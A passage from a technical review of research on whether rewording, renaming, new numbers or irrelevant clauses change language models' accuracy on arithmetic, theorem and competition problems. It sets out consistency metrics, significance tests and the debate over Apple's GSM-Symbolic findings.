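| Conditional inconsistency rate | Number of problems with y(i, 0) = 1 and at least one flip, divided by the number with y(i, 0) = 1 | 3/8, or 37.5% |

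The accuracy drop can miss changes on individual problems. With Rewording 1, accuracy stays at 80% even though the model misses a problem it originally solved and solves one it originally missed. Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as researchers add wordings, even if the differences between wordings are due to chance. Some researchers instead pick the worst wording separately for each problem, which gives the consistency rate when answers are scored as right or wrong.

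The invariance gap is the standard deviation of a model's right and wrong marks across wordings of one problem. It is largest, at 0.5, when the model gets half the wordings right, and zero when it gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Thomas and Thomas found a correlation of −0.965 between models' accuracy and their mean gap, but they point out that this follows from the algebra, because the gap is calculated from accuracy on each problem. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) instead measures the share of wordings that produce a model's most common answer to a question, whether or not that answer is correct.

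The best measure depends on how someone will use the model. Faghih and colleagues consider a user who tries k randomly chosen wordings. If A is the model's chance of success on a random wording of a given problem, then, averaging over problems,

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k,
Reliable@k = average of A^k.

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that they all do. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy as one that solves every problem in 60% of its wordings. With five wordings, the first model scores 60% on both measures, while the second scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5. The second is better for someone who can check each answer and try again, and the first for someone who can't. Faghih and colleagues found a milder example among real models that call software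 tools. GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal average accuracy, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5.

### When low consistency restates low accuracy

The consistency rate is easy to misread because it requires a correct answer to every wording of a problem. If a model is right 86% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all six wordings of a problem correctly with probability 0.86⁶, or about 40%. At 96.4% accuracy, the figure is 80%. A 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 40-point difference in consistency, although neither model is particularly sensitive to rewording.

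The table compares this calculation with the results on FormInv's 50 theorems.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy⁶ | Observed consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 65% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% |
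| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |

Theorems had different numbers of paraphrases, so Thomas and Thomas used a more exact method. They shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all its answers 10,000 times, which preserves the model's accuracy but breaks any link between answers to the same theorem. After shuffling, the spread between the models' consistency rates was 40.3 points, more than the 32 points observed, so differences in accuracy can account for the whole observed spread.

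The real consistency rates were about nine points higher than the shuffled ones on average, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. A model that fails one wording of a theorem is more likely to fail another, and this clustering raises consistency because it concentrates the errors on fewer theorems. A model with 86% accuracy over six wordings could have a consistency rate anywhere from 16%, if it never failed the same problem twice, to 86%, if it failed every wording of the same few problems.

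Thomas and Thomas designed the conditional inconsistency rate to remove the effect of difficulty. It counts only problems that the model solves in their original wording, and they left out paraphrases that their audit had flagged. They compared models on the 43 theorems that every model had answered correctly in the original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, failed at least one paraphrase for 18 of these theorems (41.9%), and DeepSeek V3 did so for 2 (4.7%).

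This comparison is fairer, but the rate still compounds errors over several paraphrases. Independent failure rates of about 9% and 1% per paraphrase would produce these figures over six paraphrases. The ninefold ratio is also unstable because DeepSeek's count is only two theorems. In the larger set, every model solved 84 originals, and the counts were 35 for Haiku and 8 for DeepSeek, a ratio of about four. This set includes the original 50 theorems, although Thomas and Thomas call it independent.

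Chance can inflate the conditional rate too. A model that was right 80% of the time regardless of wording would fail at least one of six rewordings 74% of the time, even after getting the original right. Thomas and Thomas therefore ran each statement eight times and counted a flip as systematic only if the model got the paraphrase right in at most a quarter of the runs. Haiku's systematic flip rate was 35.4% (95% interval 22.9% to 50.0%), close to its overall flip rate of 37.5%, so chance explains few of its flips. Haiku's interval overlaps with DeepSeek R1's, which extends to 30.6%, although Thomas and Thomas describe Haiku as clearly separate from every other model. They ran DeepSeek R1 only once per statement.

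All the original theorems are true, so Haiku's errors on them could come from a tendency to answer FALSE when a statement looks unfamiliar. To test this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false counterpart to each of the 50 theorems and paraphrased those as well. Haiku was right on every wording for 82% of the false statements but only 50% of the true ones. It therefore mainly errs by rejecting reworded true statements, which is what a tendency to answer FALSE would produce.

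### Testing whether a difference is real

McNemar's test checks whether accuracy differs between two wordings of the same problems. Let b be the number of problems answered correctly only in the original and c the number answered correctly only in the rewording. Problems with the same result in both wordings don't count. If the wording has no effect on accuracy overall, each of the b + c changes is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For large counts, researchers calculate

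χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For small counts, they use the exact probabilities of coin tosses. In the ten-problem example, rewording 2 lowered accuracy by 20 points, with b = 3 and c = 1. Four tosses split at least that unevenly 63% of the time, so the drop is no evidence of an effect. An 8–1 split, as in an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), has a probability of about 4%.

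The same test can compare two models on one set of problems. Even in the least favourable case, where Haiku and DeepSeek flipped on entirely different theorems, an 18–2 split would have a probability of about 0.0004. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, even allowing for the two models being the extremes of the group.

A model can be sensitive to wording even when the test result is not significant. McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between losses and gains, which nearly cancelled out when Hong and colleagues renamed variables. *Say It Another Way* (2025) gives the same warning about paired tests of paraphrases. Detecting sensitivity in both directions requires the comparison with repeated runs.

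Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's to three or more wordings. With m wordings, let C(j) be the number of problems answered correctly in wording j, C̄ the average of these numbers, and R(i) the number of wordings of problem i answered correctly. Then

Q = m(m − 1) · Σ (C(j) − C̄)² / Σ R(i)(m − R(i)).

In the example, Q is 57/13, or about 4.4, which is below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with four wordings. However, ten problems are too few for this approximation to be accurate. Starting with one overall test avoids some false alarms, since eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *CodeAssay* (2026) compares seven models on 185 programming tasks, using Cochran's test first and then McNemar's test for each pair.

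Both tests require one right-or-wrong result per problem in each condition, and the problems must be independent. Results from seven rewordings of one problem are not independent, so researchers should not pool them in a single McNemar's test. Faghih and colleagues account for this by resampling whole problems, with all their wordings, when they calculate confidence intervals.

Thomas and Thomas propose using Cochran's test on each theorem separately, but they do not do this. The test would not work with one answer per wording, because for a single theorem with m wordings, Q always equals m − 1 if some answers are right and others wrong, whether the model fails one wording or nearly all of them. Testing a single theorem requires repeated runs of each wording.

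Small counts also weaken FormInv's finding that models change rank from one kind of paraphrase to another. On reversed comparisons, GPT-4o made no errors and tied for first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% and came seventh. On unpacked definitions, Sonnet failed 6% and came third, while GPT-4o failed 10% and came seventh. The published totals imply that there were only 12 reversed comparisons, of which Sonnet failed two, and that Sonnet failed three unpacked definitions and GPT-4o failed five. Neither difference would be significant under McNemar's test. On the larger set, Sonnet's failure rate for reversed comparisons fell to 8.3%. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the exact rankings, and it would take many more paraphrases of each kind to show that the two models have opposite weaknesses.

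## Do new numbers and irrelevant sentences defeat models on school arithmetic?

The best-known dispute about reworded problems began in October 2024, when Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, a team mostly from Apple, argued in *GSM-Symbolic* that language models do not genuinely reason about school arithmetic. They started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations. The best models of the time solved about 95% of its test problems, but because the problems are public, a model may have seen them and their answers during training.

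Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test problems into templates. A template replaces the names and numbers with blanks, lists what may go in each blank, and adds conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as Anna not giving away more pens than she has. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems. They checked ten versions of every template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved.

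They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and asked for a step-by-step solution. The table gives the accuracy of six models on the 100 original problems, the new versions, and versions with an irrelevant clause added.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
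|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

### New names, new numbers and extra steps

Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems were in the training data. Scores also varied from one set of 100 problems to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

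To separate the two kinds of change, they also made versions with only new names and versions with only new numbers. With new names, the models' average scores stayed close to their scores on the originals, though scores still varied between sets. With new numbers, the averages fell and scores varied more. Changing the numbers, which alters a problem's content but not the method of solving it, therefore had a larger effect than changing the names, which alters only the surface.

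Another experiment made the problems longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 a minute after ten minutes. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4%, then to 37.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought accuracy was falling faster than the number of steps was rising, and took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the added clauses change the answer and make the problem harder for anyone, so these results provide little evidence about invariance. o1-preview also showed no such decline, scoring 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the three versions.

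They concluded from this that current language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning, and that the models instead tried to reproduce the solution steps in their training data.

### Five small kiwis

In their most striking test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and the small open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

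Every model lost accuracy on GSM-NoOp. The often-quoted figure of 65% refers to Phi-3-mini, which fell more than 65 percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The strongest model, o1-preview, scored 15 points lower than on the versions without the irrelevant clause.

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues had already published GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, and shown that the sentences impaired models' performance. They focused on ways of prompting the models. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the difficulty was more fundamental, because solved examples in the prompt did not remove it. In one experiment, they showed a model eight solved versions of the problem it was about to receive, all without the added clause. In another, they showed it eight different problems that contained irrelevant clauses, with solutions that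 ignored them. The second set of examples did not help Llama3-8B and slightly worsened Phi-3's performance, but the first set helped some weaker models considerably.

### How much of the variation is chance?

Among 50 sets of 100 problems, two can differ by 15 points by chance. Suppose a model has an 82% chance of solving each problem, which matches Phi-3.5-mini's average accuracy on the new versions. Its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 17 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 3.4 points for Phi-3.5-mini, which is no more than chance would produce.

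Whether the drop from the original problems to the new versions is statistically significant depends on whether the original score is treated as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores. By that test, Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 88% to 82.1% is about 12 standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence of a real drop. But the 88% comes from only 100 problems, and the model could easily have scored 84% or 92% on another 100 of the same difficulty. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued for a test that treats both scores as uncertain. By that test, the fall is only about 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant.

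In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They do not think a good reasoner's answers should resemble coin tosses. Suppose a test has ten primary-school and ten secondary-school questions, and a pupil can do all the primary-school ones and none of the others. The pupil will score 10 out of 20 every time, whereas someone who tossed a coin for each question would score anywhere from about 6 to 14. Similarly, a model that understands a problem about Oliver should solve it whatever name is used, and a model that doesn't should fail it every time. They reported that Gemma2-9B did not show this consistency when only the names changed.

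This reply replaces the claim that new versions lower a model's accuracy with the claim that the model's answers are not invariant under renaming. The new claim does not require a significant drop in accuracy, and the evidence supports it for some models of the time. However, it holds models to the standard of a perfect reasoner. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people also make slips, which they believe are very rare on school arithmetic, but they did not measure how often this happens. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much variation would distinguish a model that does not understand a problem from one that understands it but makes occasional mistakes.

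### Giving each template its own difficulty

Neither significance test accounts for the pairing of each new version with a particular original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 21 open models and analysed the results with a mixed model, a statistical method that can account for this pairing.

Their mixed model gives every template its own baseline difficulty and then estimates a single shift that applies to all new versions:

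log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + shift if the problem is a new version.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a problem 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If a language model fails a template's original and all 50 of its variants, the failures are attributed to a hard template and don't affect the estimated shift. If it solves the original but fails 20 of the variants, those failures are evidence of a negative shift. To judge how certain the shift is, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of 100 templates each, allowing repeats within a sample and keeping each template's versions together, and checked how often the estimated shift changed sign.

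Eight of the 20 models scored significantly lower on the new versions, and none scored significantly higher. After a correction for running 20 tests, only the fall for phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, was still significant. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. Its odds of solving a new version were about a quarter of its odds of solving the original.

A real effect could still fail to reach significance, because with 100 originals only large falls are detectable in a single model. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a loss of 5.3 points. This suggests a real effect, but the evidence is weaker than 19 independent results would be, because every model faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, almost every model would lose a few points.

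The repeated runs also cast doubt on some of the published figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7B scored 50.0% on the original problems and 25.6% on the new versions, while Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. For Llama3-8B, the former reported a rise of 13.6 points and the latter a fall of 7.6. Długosz and colleagues suggest that different versions of the models or small differences in the prompts caused the discrepancies. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, however, five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on the new versions. Different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so some of these scores probably belong to only one model of the pair, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the discrepancies.

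### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger whole numbers than the originals, which also makes them harder in one respect. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets, far more than chance would explain.

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this possibility and dismissed it, because they found that the range of numbers had not grown much and that models rarely made errors in calculations of this size. They checked the equations Gemma2-9B-it wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But a solution contains several equations, so this small difference adds up. Over four equations, the chance of at least one error rises from 4.3% to 6.6%, which could explain about 2 of the 8 points this model lost.

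For some other models, larger numbers seem to explain more of the fall in accuracy. Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to their analysis of the eight models with significant falls. It sums the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem, so a problem containing 10 and 1,000 gets 1 + 3 = 4. Four of the eight models made more errors on problems with larger numbers. After the analysis accounted for number size, the difference between the original problems and the new versions remained significant in only four of the eight.

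One of those four was phi-2, but a further experiment suggests that it too struggled with calculation. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program for each problem and ran the program to get the answer, phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the new versions, so it could evidently set up the new problems as well as the old ones. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning. One may define reasoning differently, but a model that fails because 347 × 28 is harder than 3 × 4 has not responded inconsistently to two statements of the same problem.

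For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation for the fall in performance other than patterns learnt in training. Even for these models, the fall was no longer significant when the researchers reworded the solved examples in the prompt.

### Is the added clause really irrelevant?

These statistical objections do not apply to GSM-NoOp, where accuracy falls by far too much to be chance. The main objection to that test is that a reader may reasonably take an added detail as a hint about what the question is asking, as with the remark that some of Anna's pens no longer write.

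This objection applies to some of the published examples more than others. The kiwi problem is fairly safe from it, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. In another example, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is plainly wrong. A third problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Donated bread still costs money, so the intended answer is $60. But the word "if" ties the question to the plan, and a reader might well conclude that the asker wants the donated items left out. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left them out and answered $39.

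Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp problems, so repeating the test requires writing new ones. In March 2026, independent researchers did this to test the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template, and had Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each in the style of Apple's examples. This produced 945 usable problems, and accuracy on them fell almost as much as in the original test.

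They then had two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus, classify each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses (12%) as irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models scored at most about 2 points lower than on problems without an added clause, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o had lost 32 points in Apple's test. The re-run used a version of GPT-4o from the same period, so progress in AI since 2024 can't explain its much smaller loss here.

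Some of the clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected were clearly faulty. One said that three of a player's baskets had been reviewed and confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which changes his total and makes the answer key wrong, since the key ignored the clause. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 each last month, which a careful reader can ignore when the question is about today's price. It accepted a remark that someone had taken three unpaid days off in February, though this is also about the past and irrelevant in much the same way. The two judges also often disagreed. Opus accepted 36% of the clauses, and its agreement with GPT-5.5 was only modestly better than chance (κ = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

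A deeper worry is that the judges were also language models. If they share a tendency with the tested models to treat irrelevant details as relevant, they may label those details "ambiguous" and remove the problems that would expose the weakness. The surviving problems were not all trivial, since one mentioned a bulk discount that applied only to purchases larger than the one in question. The near-zero result also held for the larger set that Opus accepted, so it did not depend on GPT-5.5. But only human readers could show whether the rejected clauses are ambiguous to people. With just 117 problems, the re-run could not have reliably detected a fall of 3 or 4 points, although it does rule out anything close to 30.

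Ambiguity is also a weaker explanation for the small models' errors in Apple's test. Their prompts included eight solved problems in which the solution ignored an irrelevant clause, which made it fairly clear that such clauses should be ignored. A model that was only making a sensible guess about relevance should have adjusted its guess, but Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did not improve.

### Length, digits and meaning

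An added clause makes a problem longer, brings in a number, and suggests something about the situation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated these effects by adding three kinds of clause to the GSM-Symbolic problems:

- a misleading clause in the style of GSM-NoOp;
- a neutral description that contains the same numbers, with filler words such as "indeed" to equalise the length;
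- a neutral description without digits.

Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three misleading clauses for each template, and a person chose one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. Qu and Gomes then tested three open models. The table shows how many percentage points each lost when it wrote out its steps.

| Model | Neutral, no digits | Neutral, same numbers | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
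| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra length barely lowered scores. An extra number in a neutral sentence lowered them by 2 to 8 points, and a clause that suggested an operation lowered them by two to four times as much again, or more. The models were therefore responding mainly to the clause's content, as the March re-run would suggest. This alone doesn't show whether the response was sensible. Choosing clauses because they distract models may also select ambiguous ones, and Qu and Gomes checked only a sample of the finished problems by hand.

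Llama-3.3-70B lost 5 points on problems with neutral clauses that contained numbers. These clauses were written to have no bearing on the calculation, so there was little reason to use their numbers. A small part of the effect thus seems to come from the mere presence of numbers. Qu and Gomes also looked inside the models for the cause and traced the errors to the stage at which a model selects its operations.

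All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. A reasoning model would have more opportunity to identify a detail as irrelevant.

### Distractors and small reasoning models

Longer reasoning helps, but it does not make small models immune. Nazi, Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added distractors to word problems in Bangla. They used three kinds, which for Anna's pens might look like this:

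- a quantity that belongs to someone else, such as nine pens owned by her brother;
- a different property of the same things, such as the pens' length;
- an event that comes to nothing, such as a plan to buy six more pens that she then drops.

GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker with mathematical training checked that each distractor left the answer unchanged. The 3,685 problems that passed both checks contained 2.7 distractors on average, more than those in GSM-NoOp. The table shows results for two reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on two sets of problems.

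| Model and problem set | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, MGSM | 82.8% | 62.9% | 2,068 | 3,842 |
| Qwen 3 4B, MSVAMP | 78.2% | 63.1% | 1,767 | 3,522 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MGSM | 88.0% | 70.5% | 2,074 | 3,662 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MSVAMP | 81.1% | 66.9% | 1,802 | 3,534 |

The reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points while writing nearly twice as much. Ordinary models of similar size mostly lost more, up to 41 points. Quantities belonging to someone else lowered scores the most. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation here than in the March re-run, because every problem was reviewed, though by only one person. These are small models working in a language that makes up little of their training data, so the results may not carry over to large models or to English.

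In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models on harder tasks, including the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They added whole passages instead of single clauses. Some were unrelated documents or chat histories, and others were texts written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. With a random document added, the AIME score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 81.3%, and that of the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 82.7% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 76.0% to 69.8% with a random document, but it fell to 41.4% with a text that resembled the problem.

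Gricean reasoning cannot justify these losses, because nobody would expect a random document to contain a hint about a competition problem. But the losses are small for the strongest models. That year's AIME had 30 problems, so 6 points are about two problems. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy on cluttered inputs fell as chains of reasoning grew longer. This does not show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since models also tend to write more on problems they find difficult.

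### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the flower bed

The first part of GSM-Symbolic, which changes only names and numbers, has become easy even for a small recent model. Kutakh's *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (May 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a random 1,000 of the 5,000 new versions and on their originals. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the new versions. It solved only the original in 18 cases and only the new version in 5.

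If these 23 cases were independent, an 18–5 split would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 problems come from only 100 templates, so the cases aren't independent, and two or three awkward templates could account for most of the difference. Kutakh didn't test the fall itself for significance. He compared it with the falls of 1.7 and 1.4 points when Haiku wrote programs instead of solving the problems in words, and found no significant difference between the methods. Python had made up for phi-2's weak arithmetic, but Haiku's arithmetic was already good enough without it.

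Even the small fall may understate or overstate the model's weakness. Apple's problems were public before Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5, so the model may have seen some of them, which would hide a weakness. But some of its errors are not really errors. In one problem, Pat wants to fill a flower bed 111 feet long with plants that grow 12 inches wide, leaving 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants, and more cost $6 each. The answer key gives a cost of $342, based on dividing 111 by 1.5 to get 74 plants, which leaves no room for the plants themselves. Haiku allowed 2.5 feet for each plant and its gap, which gives 44 plants and a cost of $162. The last plant needs no gap after it, so 45 plants fit exactly and the best answer is $168, much closer to Haiku's answer than to the key's.

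Haiku failed every instance of this problem. Kutakh attributed this to a basic misunderstanding by the model but acknowledged that the dataset might be at fault. A dataset error like this lowers scores on the original and new versions alike, so it doesn't cause a drop from one to the other. But it means that a perfect reasoner would score below 100%, and that 96.6% may be close to the highest possible score.

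### What survives of the original claims

Mirzadeh and colleagues' methodological point has held up best. A single score on a fixed set of public problems is uncertain by several points, and testing many versions of each problem reveals variation that can't be seen in a single score. Their critics used the same templates and objected only to the conclusions drawn from them.

New names and numbers never defeated the best models. In Apple's own results, GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions. Several small models from 2024 did lose accuracy, partly because the new numbers were larger, but the evidence for each individual model except phi-2 is weak.

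The claim that irrelevant clauses lower accuracy is better supported than the claim about new numbers, but it should be narrower. In Bangla, distractors checked by a person still lower small reasoning models' accuracy by 14 to 20 points. For the strongest models, much of the apparent drop on school problems disappears when another model has judged the clauses unambiguous. None of these researchers gave the same problems to people, so nobody knows how many people would also subtract the small kiwis or leave out the donated loaves.

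Neither claim implies that language models cannot reason. A model that answers 185 in the kiwi problem has added up three days of picking, worked out that twice 44 is 88, and made one mistake about which kiwis count. A pupil who made the same mistake would have misread the question and then reasoned correctly from the misreading. A general inability to reason also could not explain why, in the same test, adding a clause lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 63 points and o1-preview's by 15.

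## How do current models handle rewrites of hard problems?

Even small models now solve nearly all school arithmetic problems regardless of the names and numbers used, so researchers studying the effects of wording have moved to harder problems. Many use competition problems with public solutions, so a model's score can again drop on a rewrite because a memorised answer no longer works, as well as because the model is sensitive to wording.

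### New stories and new names

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded problems as teachers do from one exam to the next. They took 130 competition problems, half of them from a public collection called MATH, and had two language models write four new versions of each, with different stories, wording and variable names but the same numbers and answer. Kirtane and colleagues checked the new versions by hand and tested 34 models on them.

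The strongest models' scores barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the new versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and 96.4%. Of the 34 models, 28 lost accuracy, 24 of them by less than 6 points. Two of the smallest models lost the most, 11.5 and 9.6 points.

These losses may be somewhat exaggerated. Kirtane and colleagues chose this kind of rewrite partly because the best models had done worst on it in a pilot test. Also, at least one rewrite changes the problem. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on an additional 4x dogs or Nate handed x of his dogs to Denali. This gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x = 5.

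In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give y of his signed copies to Alice. The answer key is still 5. But the ratio is now between Alice's first editions and Bob's signed copies, and a gift of signed copies doesn't add to her first editions. The literal wording gives (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), so y = 8. GPT-5 matched the key 96.9% of the time, so either few rewrites have such faults or strong models answer the problem the writer intended.

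Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used 1,051 much harder problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Four of their five kinds of rewrite change only the variable names. A variable n that stands for a number of points might become a descriptive phrase ("numberofpoints"), a string of unrelated nouns, a misleading mathematical term, or a random string of characters. The fifth kind, the "kernel variant", changes the numbers but is meant to need the same reasoning steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the 18 models and the average for all 18.

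| Model | Accuracy on originals | Descriptive | Unrelated nouns | Misleading | Random string | Kernel variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.8 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
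| All 18 models | | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

Sensible new names made little difference, while strange ones lowered scores by about 3 points on average. With more than a thousand problems, even losses of this size can be statistically significant, and for random strings they were significant at the 1% level in nine of the 18 models. Hao and colleagues highlight a loss of 4.7 points for o3 under renaming, but this is the worst of its four results, and its average loss was 2.3 points.

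Some of the loss may come from grading errors. About three-quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and a language model graded each proof against a reference solution. Strange names make proofs harder to both write and grade. Volunteers who rechecked a tenth of the grades found them highly accurate, but even a 2 or 3% error rate would matter when the effect is only 3 points.

The kernel variants lowered scores about three times as much as the worst renaming. Their new numbers change the content of the problems, so the larger loss isn't evidence about invariance, even though Hao and colleagues call the variants mathematically equivalent to the originals. Models may have memorised some of the original solutions, or the new numbers may have made the same steps harder to carry out.

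### Are larger models steadier?

De Zarzà and colleagues concluded that a model's size does not predict how stable it is across rewrites of a problem. They gave seven open models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions including the original, and counted a response as stable if its score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, was the most stable at 79.6%, compared with 69.7% for the larger Qwen3-235B. But in the other two families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more stable (67.1% to 50.7% for Hermes and 64.5% to 27.0% for gpt-oss). These results don't support their further claim that stability falls with size within families.

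The score is also a poor guide to reasoning, because it measures how closely a response resembles a reference solution. A response that ends in 17 instead of 7 could score almost the same as a correct one. De Zarzà and colleagues ran each version once and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Small reasoning models wrote about twice that much on school problems in Bangla, so the limit probably cut some models off mid-solution.

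Studies that score correct answers tend to find that stronger models are more consistent across rewrites. Thomas and Thomas found a correlation of −0.57 between a model's accuracy on the original theorems and its conditional inconsistency rate, the share of theorems it solved for which it failed at least one rewording. Negi's *GSM-Identity* compared models with people on modified school arithmetic problems. Models with about 7 billion parameters did about as well as people, while those with more than 70 billion were more accurate than people and less affected by the modifications.

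The Putnam results are consistent with this if we measure losses as a share of the problems each model originally solved. When random strings replaced the variable names, GPT-4o lost 28% of those problems, Claude Opus 4 lost 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7%. GPT-4o lost fewer points than Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.8 versus 5.4) because it had solved so few problems to begin with. Points are better for predicting how many more answers will be wrong, and proportions are better for measuring how reliably a model still solves the problems it solved before.

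### Different statements of the same fact

*InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, covers a wider range of reasoning, with 1,200 problems from 16 tasks, each in four equivalent forms. Of the 15 models tested, strong ones lost 1 to 5 points of accuracy on the transformed problems, and smaller ones lost more than 10. This agrees with the results on competition mathematics. Wasi and colleagues also report that "full consistency" was below 5% for most models, above 48% for the best, and above 98% for people.

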